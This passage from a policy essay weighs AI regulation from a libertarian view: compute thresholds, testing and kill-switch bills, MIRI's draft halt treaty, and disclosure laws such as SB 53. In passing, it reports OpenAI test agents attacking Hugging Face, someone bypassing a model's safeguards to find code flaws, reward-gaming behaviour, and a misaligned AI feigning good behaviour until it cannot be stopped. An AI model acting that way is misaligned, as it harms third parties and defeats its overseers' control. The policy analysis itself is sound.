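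Newsom's first reason is strong, but it supports a wider law at least as much as it supports having none. His second makes more sense for an AI system that screens job applicants than for one that can help design a pathogen, because the danger from the latter depends on its capabilities, which someone could misuse anywhere.

### The arithmetic of a threshold

Engineers estimate the computation needed to train a language model with a simple rule:

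operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction, and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations,

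which is just over SB 1047's line. If its developer used 15 trillion tokens instead, the total would be 9 × 10^25 and the bill wouldn't apply.

The threshold also becomes less effective over time. If better algorithms make training three times more efficient each year, a model that once took 10^26 operations to train would take a ninth as many, about 10^25, after two years and little more than 10^24 after four. A threshold that covered only the most capable models in 2024 would then miss equally capable ones in 2026.

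SB 1047's cost test would also have weakened as chip rents fell. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need about 69 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $139 million. At $1, the same training run would cost about $69 million, which is below the bill's $100 million threshold. The model would then not have been covered, because it had to pass both the computing and cost tests.

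Libertarians call such thresholds arbitrary because the number of operations used to train a model doesn't measure how much damage it can do. The law firm Pillsbury made a similar point about SB 1047, which it said would apply to all large-scale models regardless of their potential for harm. Safety advocates worry about dangerous models that fall below the threshold. Both complaints are correct, and both arise because training computation is an imperfect measure of danger.

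The best defence of a compute threshold is that a developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities. Regulators can therefore use the threshold to decide which developers must take precautions during training, when a model might already escape, and use later tests to decide whether it can be released. But somebody has to keep lowering the threshold as algorithms improve, and libertarians won't like giving an official the power to bring smaller and smaller companies under the law.

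### Testing without a pass mark

Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a milder version in September 2025. The US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) again uses the 10^26 threshold and would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and the model's parameters on request. Anyone who released a covered model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

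The bill sets no standard that a model has to meet, so a company that had cooperated could release its model even if the model did terribly in the tests. That makes the bill much less intrusive than a licence, but the department would have to recommend a permanent system, including licensing requirements, within 360 days. It would also have to draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence, and the bill mentions nationalisation as one of them. The programme would expire after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Libertarians familiar with Higgs's ratchet will probably give more weight to the possible future powers than to the expiry date.

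Some definitions in the bill are very broad. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which an AI system pursues goals its designers didn't intend, so the boat that circled to collect points would qualify. However, the bill tightly limits officials' power to change the threshold. The energy secretary could propose a new definition of a covered model, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it. This protects small companies from a regulator that wants to expand its reach, but it also means the threshold would probably stay at 10^26 long after it had stopped covering the right models.

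The ban applies only when a model leaves its developer's custody. Helen Toner raised the issue of models that companies use internally in a May 2026 press article, which the campaign group Encode AI reposted. Two months later, agents that OpenAI was still testing attacked Hugging Face. Approval before release would have come too late to stop that attack.

### The White House's voluntary review

The Trump administration at first opposed this kind of oversight. Then in April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Within weeks the White House was considering a rule requiring government approval before release. Encode's reposted article quotes Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, as saying that companies would release models after they had "been proven safe, just like an FDA drug".

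Free-market groups objected at once. Adam Thierer of R Street argued in the same article for regulating after the fact. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute argued in the Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026) that the government could already test models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that had voluntary agreements with most frontier developers. Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier proposed a similar plan, which the free-market James Madison Institute describes as having developers share models with CAISI a few weeks before release if the models had new kinds of abilities.

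Trump postponed the order in May, then signed a softer one on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* tells agencies to build a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough to count as "covered". Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they share the model with other trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that the May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry had wanted 14. Under section 3(c), the order does not authorise any compulsory licence.

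A test of abilities avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) calls the benchmark a sturdier basis for reviewing models than the one in President Biden's 2023 order. A writer for Just Security thought the main flaw was that developers could decline to take part. Another disadvantage is that the test is classified, so a company can't know in advance what it has to do to pass.

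The review stayed voluntary for ten days. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and a related model, Fable, barring foreign nationals from using them even if they lived in the United States. Anthropic couldn't separate those users from everyone else, so it shut both models down. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, the government acted because someone had bypassed a model's safeguards and got it to identify security flaws in code. Ball called the decision "simply cartoonish" and couldn't tell whether officials were targeting Anthropic or were just extreme about national security.

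Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 organisations that the White House had approved. OpenAI said it did this at the government's request and didn't want such a process to become the long-term default. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites a report that the administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. Fable also returned, with a new filter that refused more requests. In August the administration reportedly finished the framework for its voluntary reviews but did not publish it.

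Londoño's *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Cato, 2026) called the result "a licensing system in disguise" and argued that it was in some ways worse than an FDA for AI. The FDA has to give technical reasons tied to particular risks, and a company can challenge them. Anthropic, by contrast, was not told beforehand that the rule might apply to it and had to negotiate in private. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complained that even the administration didn't seem to know what a company had to do to win approval.

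The Center for American Progress, which usually sides with Democrats, reached nearly the same conclusion. It imagined a president secretly letting the Republican Party use a new model before an election while the Democrats waited. Both think tanks asked Congress to write a law, though the Center for American Progress was more willing to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to court review.

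This episode supports Ball's prediction that security officials would seize control of powerful models whether or not libertarians agreed to regulation. The disclaimer in Section 3(c) didn't prevent this because it limits only the order's own section on frontier models, and the Commerce Department used a separate power over exports. A statute creating a narrow licence wouldn't have prevented this either, unless it also limited the other powers officials could use against the same models.

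Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who shares many libertarian instincts but thinks AI could well kill everyone, also disliked the arrangement. He complained in *Fable 6 The Return of the King* that a release now probably needed agreement from several officials, starting with those at Commerce and the Pentagon. But he also wrote in *The Once and Future Fable 5* that more capable models need more regulation.

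### Shutdown switches

Another group of bills would let companies release a model without permission but require them to be able to turn it off. This is fairly simple for a model on the developer's own servers, because the developer can stop the programs that run it and cut off customers. The developer can't do the same to a stolen copy, or to an open-weight model on other people's computers. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point says in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that in an emergency you would have to find all the AI before you could shut it down. A sudden shutdown could also disrupt hospitals or banks that depend on the model.

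Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would cover a system if its training cost over $100 million in computing and its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after a catastrophic incident, and a company that defied an emergency order would owe up to $20 million a day.

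Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but it probably wouldn't have covered that breach. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems that a company offers to others. Its revenue test also seems to exempt a new model during its first year, when people know least about it. A switch helps only if someone decides to use it, and OpenAI's staff had treated the early signs of trouble as minor faults.

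Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed a simpler AI Emergency Button Act, which would leave the company in control of the switch. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance it by unanimous consent. News' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, the senator most closely associated with libertarianism, objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead, but Kennedy refused because he expected it to cause delay.

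Paul's question is a fair criticism of a vague definition, but a cost threshold like Lieu's would exclude most prescription software. The harder question is who gets to order a shutdown. Kennedy's version gives the government no new power to silence a company, but it relies on the company to switch off a profitable product just when its managers have most reason to hope that the problem is minor. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier and Lisa Klaassen (2026) warn that legislators have left unclear who would use the switch, what it would turn off and what would justify using it.

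### Proposals and law at the end of 2026

By late November 2026 Congress had passed none of these bills. The June executive order was in force, but it created no legal duty for developers.

| Measure | Main requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Developer assesses its own model before release | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Compulsory tests with no pass mark | Proposed |
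| Executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary access for up to 30 days | In force |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Shutdown capability, government can order its use | Proposed, in committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Shutdown capability, company controls it | Proposed, fast-track attempt blocked |
| American AI Security Act | Compulsory NSA review before release | Proposed, in committee |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Permits for training, approval before release | Proposed, in committee |
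| Anthropic's draft bill | A judge can block a release | Not introduced |

The bills differ most in what happens if officials do nothing. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes the strictest, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would ban superintelligence and set up a Department of Artificial Intelligence, and companies would need the department's authorisation to develop or release other advanced models. If the department did not act on an application, the company could not proceed. The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison* adds that the head of the department alone could decide which models counted as advanced.

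Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler's American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would set a deadline for the government to review a model before its release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the NSA would have 30 days to assess whether the model could help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and could take 30 more. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations, but could release the model if the agency missed its deadline. American drug companies worked under a similar rule from 1938 to 1962.

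A 60-day limit also greatly reduces the harm from delay. Matthew Barnett estimates that a one-year pause would have to reduce the chance of catastrophe by about 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile. At that rate, a review that delayed every release by 60 days, while work on the next model continued, would need to reduce it by only about 0.12 points. A nine-year review, like the slowest ones for aircraft, would need to reduce it by about 6 points. Someone who puts the total risk at 1% could accept the 60-day review but not the nine-year one, because a 1% risk can't fall by 6 points.

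Under Anthropic's draft bill, only the Commerce Department could try to block a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). It would need to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Anthropic had obvious reasons to want a judge involved, because it had lost two products to an unexplained order in June. Libertarians should find this easier to accept than a licence, because the model stays on sale unless the government can show in public that it is dangerous. People who expect a misaligned AI to behave well until nobody can stop it will doubt that the government could produce such evidence in time.

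## Halting development: treaties, chip monitoring and force

Under a licensing system, a company can still build a more powerful AI model if an official agrees, but a halt forbids it altogether. The signatories of the 2023 open letter asked for a six-month halt, while researchers at MIRI think one may have to last decades. In either case, a country has little reason to stop its own companies if other countries carry on. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if China stopped too, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

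A paper by Scher and colleagues at MIRI includes a draft treaty of fifteen articles. They admit that no government is currently willing to sign it.

### What the draft treaty would require

The treaty would ban any new training run of more than 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 1047. A model with 10 billion parameters would reach the limit after about 17 trillion tokens of text. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about three times the computation the treaty would allow. People could keep using existing models of any size, but could not train them further with more than 10^23 operations.

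A developer would need permission for a training run of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations. It would have to show its code and data to a new international body and use only approved training methods. An American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, would then have to approve the run in writing. Sixteen H100s, Nvidia chips widely used for AI, can perform 10^22 operations in about a week, which costs roughly $5,600 at $2 per chip-hour. A start-up in Texas would therefore need a Chinese inspector's approval for a run of that size, though the international body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

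Outsiders cannot see how many operations a company has used, so governments would have to find the chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be housed in a registered facility. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they were. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger building and use it remotely.

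The table gives Scher and colleagues' estimates of how quickly clusters of different sizes could reach the banned limit and how long the authorities would take to register them.

| Size of cluster (H100s) | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Registered by |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
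| 1 | 32 years | Never |

Small clusters are harder to find, but anyone using one would also need longer to do anything dangerous. The schedule is sensible, though it contradicts the treaty's text, which gives governments 120 days to register every cluster above the limit.

Even after a large data centre was registered, inspectors would have to watch it continuously, because its owner could break the rules in an afternoon. They would use cameras, power measurements and spot checks in which they rerun the owner's programs. They could also limit the speed of the cables between chips. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so slow cables would prevent training but still allow finished models to run. If inspectors couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch those chips off.

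The treaty would also control the supply of new chips. That supply depends on a few companies, which makes it easier to control. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the advanced ones, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Inspectors would track each chip from the factory to a registered data centre, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Countries outside the treaty would normally get neither chips nor the equipment to make them. MIRI argues that the treaty could therefore work without every country's agreement, because members would control the hardware that anyone else would need.

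A council, initially just the United States and China, would run the system by consensus. A serious weakness is that either country could block an inspection of itself, because the council must agree unanimously before inspectors can make a short-notice visit to a suspicious site. To make up for this, Scher and colleagues would have each government keep watching the other with its own intelligence services, and have members offer asylum to whistleblowers.

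### Few sites and cheaper training

Supporters of a halt say it would interfere with almost no one, because few companies train advanced models and few buildings can hold enough chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find any data centre with about 10,000 H100s from its size and electricity use, but they are less sure about one with 1,000. Sixteen H100s could not be found that way, because they use about 11 kilowatts, no more than some home chargers for electric cars. Scher and colleagues also estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and 100,000 of those in one place could reach the ban's limit in three hours.

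More efficient training is a bigger problem, as it would have been for SB 1047. The paper cites a 2024 estimate that training becomes three times as efficient each year. If that continued, the largest cluster allowed without registration would have to shrink from 16 H100s to about five after one year, two after the second and less than one after the third. After four years, a home computer with a fifth of an H100's power could do what 16 H100s do now. Inspectors would then have to monitor people's homes, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider wrong in any case.

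They therefore propose to ban much of the research that makes training cheaper. The ban would cover better training methods for general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips and ways of spreading a training run over many small sites. Members would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Governments could interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in some organisations.

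The ban makes it much harder to claim that only a few people need monitoring. Scher and colleagues count about 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies, about 70,000 people who attend the main conferences and roughly a million employees at the relevant hardware companies. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the dangerous research, and they would exempt narrow applications such as drug discovery. Even so, a halt enforced only by monitoring buildings would stop working within a few years, and a lasting one would have to control what some scientists study.

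The treaty also assumes that existing models are safe to run. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that those models probably couldn't speed up AI research much. If later models can, inspectors would have to check what people ask the models to do, which would be much more intrusive than checking whether a chip is training a model. This gives supporters of a halt a reason to want it soon. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, advises against taking smaller steps first.

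### States that refuse

If a country kept trying to build superintelligence, the treaty's members would start with sanctions, frozen assets and visa bans, and could appeal to the United Nations Security Council. If those failed or time was short, they could sabotage the project's computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. They would have to explain publicly what they were attacking and stop once the danger had passed. They couldn't annex territory or overthrow the government, and other members would promise not to retaliate.

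Yudkowsky (2023) had made this idea notorious two years earlier with *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a *Time* article that called for a worldwide end to large training runs, including military ones. He wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and that countries with nuclear weapons should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" if preventing such runs required it. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that he was asking people to fear a hypothetical danger more than the war his plan might cause. The headline describes his priorities fairly, though he wanted governments to enforce a treaty and wasn't calling for a nuclear war.

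Suppose that bombing a data centre has a 2% chance of starting a nuclear war that kills 2 billion people. The expected cost is 40 million lives. If only lives in the present population count, the attack is worthwhile when the data centre has more than a 0.5% chance of killing all 8 billion people, since

0.005 × 8,000,000,000 = 40,000,000.

By that test, Yudkowsky could easily accept the attack, but the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project couldn't, because their median estimate of the danger from all AI by 2100 was 0.12%. Even a pessimist would need good intelligence about the particular building, because a harmless data centre would look much the same from the air as a dangerous one.

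The draft treaty is modelled partly on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which probably kept many countries from building bombs. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea built them anyway. Scher and colleagues say that superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once", and by that standard the nuclear treaty has failed four times. They say their treaty must therefore be stricter and mention force openly.

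### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the general theory behind such controls in his 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been good for humanity or mixed, but the urn might contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments have only a limited ability to prevent crime, countries have no reliable way to solve global problems together, and people's motives are so diverse that a few would cause destruction even at great cost to themselves. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a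 critical commentary, cites Bostrom's definition of devastation, which is broader than extinction and includes any event that kills at least 15% of the world's population.

In Bostrom's best-known example, physicists discover that anybody can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a source of electricity. Banning those materials would be hopeless, so a government that wanted to save its cities would need to know what everyone was doing almost all the time. Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which each person wears a device with cameras and microphones.

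Bostrom says that worldwide surveillance and government would protect civilisation against many kinds of black ball, and that this is a reason for wanting them. The strength of that reason depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true. He also warns that they could create dangers of their own, including totalitarianism. People often overstate his claim by saying that he recommends this system. Hanson's *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply on Overcoming Bias, quotes his statement that arguing for the hypothesis is not a primary purpose of his paper. Still, his critics have some basis for their reading, because he does write that civilisation would need constant worldwide surveillance to have a general defence against discoveries that let individuals kill millions.

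AI developers don't want to destroy anything, and they need expensive data centres, so AI doesn't yet resemble a homemade nuclear bomb. But if training kept getting cheaper, halting development would eventually depend on the restraint of everyone with a good computer.

### Huemer's challenge to libertarians

Michael Huemer, a philosopher at the University of Colorado, has argued in a book that governments have no special right to be obeyed. Yet in *The Case for Tyranny*, Huemer (2020) presented an argument for an intrusive state because he couldn't answer it and hoped his readers could.

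He begins by calculating that if 8 billion people at a time live for 80 years each, and humanity lasts another million years, about 100 trillion people will be born. An act with a one-in-a-million chance of ending humanity therefore has an expected loss of 100 million lives. He then observes that technology keeps making people more powerful at lower cost, and that almost any technology that can do great good can also do great harm. If this continues for long enough, one person will be able to destroy everything cheaply, and somebody among the 8 billion people alive will want to.

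Huemer doesn't assume that people are generally wicked. He replied to one reader that murder is already rare, but not rare enough. If one person in a billion tried to destroy the world each year, there would be eight attempts a year and 800 in a century. For humanity to have an even chance of surviving the century, something would have to stop about 99.9% of them.

He considers three solutions. Governments could tightly control a few dangerous technologies, which has worked for nuclear weapons, but they might not recognise the next one in time. People could build defences, but it is usually easier to destroy than to protect. Or everyone could be watched constantly, government officials most closely. He leaves a fourth space blank for a better idea.

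One reader answered that states have historically been the most effective means of destroying whole peoples. Huemer agreed, but said this didn't solve the problem of dangerous individuals. Another reader suggested making manufacturers pay for any harm their customers caused, so that they would vet buyers carefully. That might prevent many ordinary crimes, but nobody could collect compensation after an extinction, as Soares points out about insurance.

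The 99.9% figure also counts against Huemer's third solution, a surveillance state. No police force has ever been nearly that effective, so such a state might take away everyone's privacy and still fail. For AI, his first solution is much more promising, because the dangerous activity still needs equipment that governments can find. A libertarian who fears a surveillance state should therefore consider an early, narrow control on chips, though she may reasonably worry that politicians will make the same argument about later technologies.

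### Tabarrok's answer

Before writing about AI regulation, Maxwell Tabarrok replied to Bostrom in an essay defending what he calls Enlightenment values. He thinks mass surveillance would be a bad idea even if preventing extinction were all that mattered.

His first reason is that a government able to prevent a disaster may not do so. He notes that economists have known for centuries that farm subsidies are wasteful, yet almost every country pays them because farmers are well organised. A state that watched everyone could stay rich and powerful without stopping pandemics, and might even start one to keep its position. He would rather leave decisions about technology to many separate people, who compete with one another and don't all make the same mistake.

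He also thinks faster progress could make the world safer, because slow progress may mean a long wait between a dangerous technology and a defense against it. Vaccines, better masks or stronger immune systems, for example, might protect people from an engineered virus without any surveillance.

One critic answered that discovering an antidote doesn't protect anybody until people have it. An attacker needs to release a virus only once, while defenders have to distribute a vaccine everywhere. Tabarrok replied that the outcome depends on cost, and that a virus costing $5 per infection might be harmless if a vaccine cost $1 per dose. This is plausible for viruses, but it is harder to say what the equivalent of a vaccine would be for a misaligned superintelligence. The obvious candidate is an aligned superintelligence, which nobody knows how to build. Tabarrok's doubts about government apply to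 AI much better than his hopes for an antidote do.

### Authoritarianism and the burden of proof

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, accuses them of "astoundingly casual authoritarianism". In the book, they propose a limit of eight advanced chips, half the draft treaty's figure, and say that such measures wouldn't change most people's daily lives much. The reviewer thinks a ban enforced by armed international bodies would put the world on a permanent wartime footing.

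Both descriptions are partly true. Very few individuals own eight H100s, and most people would notice only that AI had stopped improving. But a halt would greatly affect researchers if they had to report their jobs to the government or could go to prison for publishing an algorithm. It would also do more harm than it appears to if advanced AI could greatly extend life. At a death rate of 0.7% a year, about 13% of people would die during a twenty-year halt. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10%, cares only about people alive now and thinks AI would have prevented all those deaths should reject the halt even if it removed the whole risk.

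The review is weaker on the technology. It says that language models only predict text, and that programmers deliberately design the parts of an AI agent that set goals and make plans. But nobody designed the plan OpenAI's agents followed when they attacked Hugging Face.

The reviewer also demands extraordinary evidence for an extraordinary claim. In *Half the public wants to pause AI*, published in *Reason*, Ibrahim (2026) similarly asks why regulators should be able to measure a risk that AI companies struggle to measure themselves. A halt doesn't require regulators to measure that risk. Scher and colleagues set their limits low because nobody can predict a model's capabilities before training it. Under their draft, anyone who breaks the training rules without authorisation "shall be assumed" to be trying to create superintelligence, so a developer couldn't defend itself by showing that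 its model was harmless.

When nobody can measure a danger, the side with the burden of proof will lose. Libertarians usually put that burden on whoever wants to use force, and supporters of a halt put it on whoever is endangering other people. Nozick's work on risk doesn't settle which of them is right. A short halt with a fixed end would at least reduce the harm from a wrong answer, and a halt of several decades should require much stronger evidence.

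### World government and free speech

Peter Thiel fears a single world state at least as much as the dangers it would claim to prevent. In a 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times*, he speculated, partly in religious terms, that a world tyrant could take power by talking constantly about Armageddon. Bryan Caplan's estimates also give libertarians a reason to fear a world state.

The draft treaty falls well short of a world government. The United States and China would keep their own armies and could veto each other's decisions, and according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a member could leave with 12 months' notice. But two governments would decide how much computing power everyone else could use, and members could bomb countries that had never signed. Much of Thiel's fear therefore still applies, especially for people outside those two countries.

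Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the system, but think the alternative is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they write, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. This is a good reply to someone who expects a single winner, but it is less persuasive to people who, like Robin Hanson, expect many competitors and so don't expect that concentration of power.

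It is also unclear when the halt would end. The paper suggests waiting until alignment researchers have a years-long record of success and broadly agree on their methods. The council would have to agree to relax the limits, so one country could keep them in place by refusing. Critics have complained that the treaty has no exit plan. A commenter on *New Report*, a LessWrong post about it, pointed out that the treaty at least creates a body that can change the rules, but this won't reassure libertarians who have read Higgs on emergency powers.

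In the United States, the research ban might also violate the First Amendment's protection of speech. Scher and colleagues cite a nuclear precedent. Since 1946, American law has treated information about making atomic weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 the government used this law to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the law was constitutional.

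A ban on AI research would probably be harder to defend in court. It would cover ordinary mathematical methods that have many harmless uses and that researchers have published freely for decades. A treaty wouldn't solve this problem, because the Supreme Court indicated in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that treaties can't override constitutional rights. Limits on chips and large training runs would be safer in court than limits on publishing, but they would become less effective if training became cheaper.

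### Voluntary slowdowns

Companies could slow down without treaties, chip monitoring or force. The leading laboratories ignored the 2023 open letter, but by September 2026 slowing down had supporters inside the industry, including Dario Amodei and the employees who signed the letter in favour of "pacing the frontier".

A voluntary slowdown violates nobody's rights, so rights-based libertarians have no reason to oppose it. Companies that agreed on a schedule might break antitrust law, but many libertarians dislike that law anyway and could support an exemption for safety agreements, even if they suspected the companies of wanting to save money. Such an agreement would be fragile, though. Cartels often fall apart because each member can gain by cheating, and an AI company could gain a great deal by secretly training a better model. The six-month lead that Scher and colleagues estimated would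 also limit a slowdown by American companies alone.

Scientists have agreed to limit their own research before. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists adopted voluntary guidelines for combining DNA from different organisms, including a ban on some especially dangerous experiments. They had much less money at stake than today's AI companies do.

Governments could also begin with milder measures. MIRI describes a series of steps that starts with the United States and China promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. The two countries would then count their chips, warn each other before major training runs and test ways of checking data centres, and only later agree on binding limits. Libertarians might accept an exchange of warnings between governments, since it wouldn't require anyone to stop working. They would probably object to the chip count, because a government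 that knows where the large clusters are can seize them more easily.

### What the public wants

In September 2026 Ibrahim reported on a poll that Public First conducted for *Politico* of more than 2,000 people in each of six countries. In every country, more people supported a pause than continued development.

| Country | Support a pause |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 51% |
| Canada | 50% |
| United States | 48% |
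| France | 48% |
| Spain | 47% |
| Germany | 45% |

With samples of about 2,000, each figure could be two points too high or too low, so the differences among the countries near the top aren't meaningful. The wording matters more, because people who supported a pause were agreeing both that "AI is now good enough" and that development should pause to reduce risks. Some may simply be satisfied with the AI they have.

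Support in the United States fell a little when the poll mentioned foreign competition. Among Americans, 43% said their country should be willing to fall behind others in AI, and 37% said it should not allow that to happen. In Britain and Canada, 53% were willing to fall behind. In the same poll, 78% of Americans thought there was a risk that advanced AI could "destroy humanity", but someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand could honestly give that answer.

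Many voters seem to want AI to slow down, and a politician could fairly cite the poll that Ibrahim reports in favour of negotiations. But the results don't show how many people would support inspections by Chinese officials, a ban on publishing research or airstrikes on data centres, so they aren't evidence that voters would accept what a lasting halt requires.

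## Disclosure laws and federal preemption

A disclosure law requires a company to tell the public or the government what it is building but doesn't stop it from building anything, so supporting one is a much smaller concession for libertarians than supporting a licence or a halt. In October 2024, about two weeks after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo jointly proposed such rules, though they still disagreed about the bill.

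### The Ball–Kokotajlo proposal

Ball and Kokotajlo gave their reasons in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They agreed that nobody knew how capable AI would become over the next ten years, and that the people with the best evidence worked for a few companies that now rarely published their research. Voters who know too little may support harmful laws or fail to support needed ones. Ball and Kokotajlo also feared that a company could build a world-changing system almost in secret, known only to its staff and perhaps a few senior officials, a fear that libertarians and alignment researchers can share.

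They proposed four measures, which legislators could require or companies could adopt voluntarily.

1. A company tells the public when it first finds that a model in development has a major new ability, as its own safety plan defines one. It doesn't have to explain how it achieved this, and a government office could make the announcement without naming the company.
2. A company publishes the goals and principles that it trains its models to follow. OpenAI calls its version a model spec, and Anthropic calls its version a constitution.
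3. A company publishes its safety cases, meaning its reasons for believing that its models will follow those principles or at least won't cause a catastrophe. It may black out sensitive details, and no official has to approve the document.
4. The law protects employees who report lawbreaking or extreme risks. Ball and Kokotajlo thought the final version of SB 1047 had come close to getting this right.

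The second measure would help users tell a fault from a deliberate choice. A chatbot that gives slanted political answers might be malfunctioning or doing exactly what its developer wanted, whereas anyone could see that the boat circling for points had gone wrong. The third measure requires the most from companies, and Ball could probably accept it only because officials couldn't use it to block a release.

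### What the laws require

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53, which took effect in January 2026.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, but it puts most of the duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risk, respond to the results, and protect their models from theft. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

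A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office. If somebody's life is in immediate danger, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The definition of an incident is narrow. The theft of a model, or a developer's loss of control over it, counts only if somebody is killed or injured. Deception by a model counts only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report it to California.

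New York's RAISE Act copies most of this. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed it in December 2025 and amended it the following March. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendments cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. New York sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California does. Large developers must also file a statement naming their main owners and pay a fee before they can operate in the state. This is registration rather than licensing, because no official has to approve the statement.

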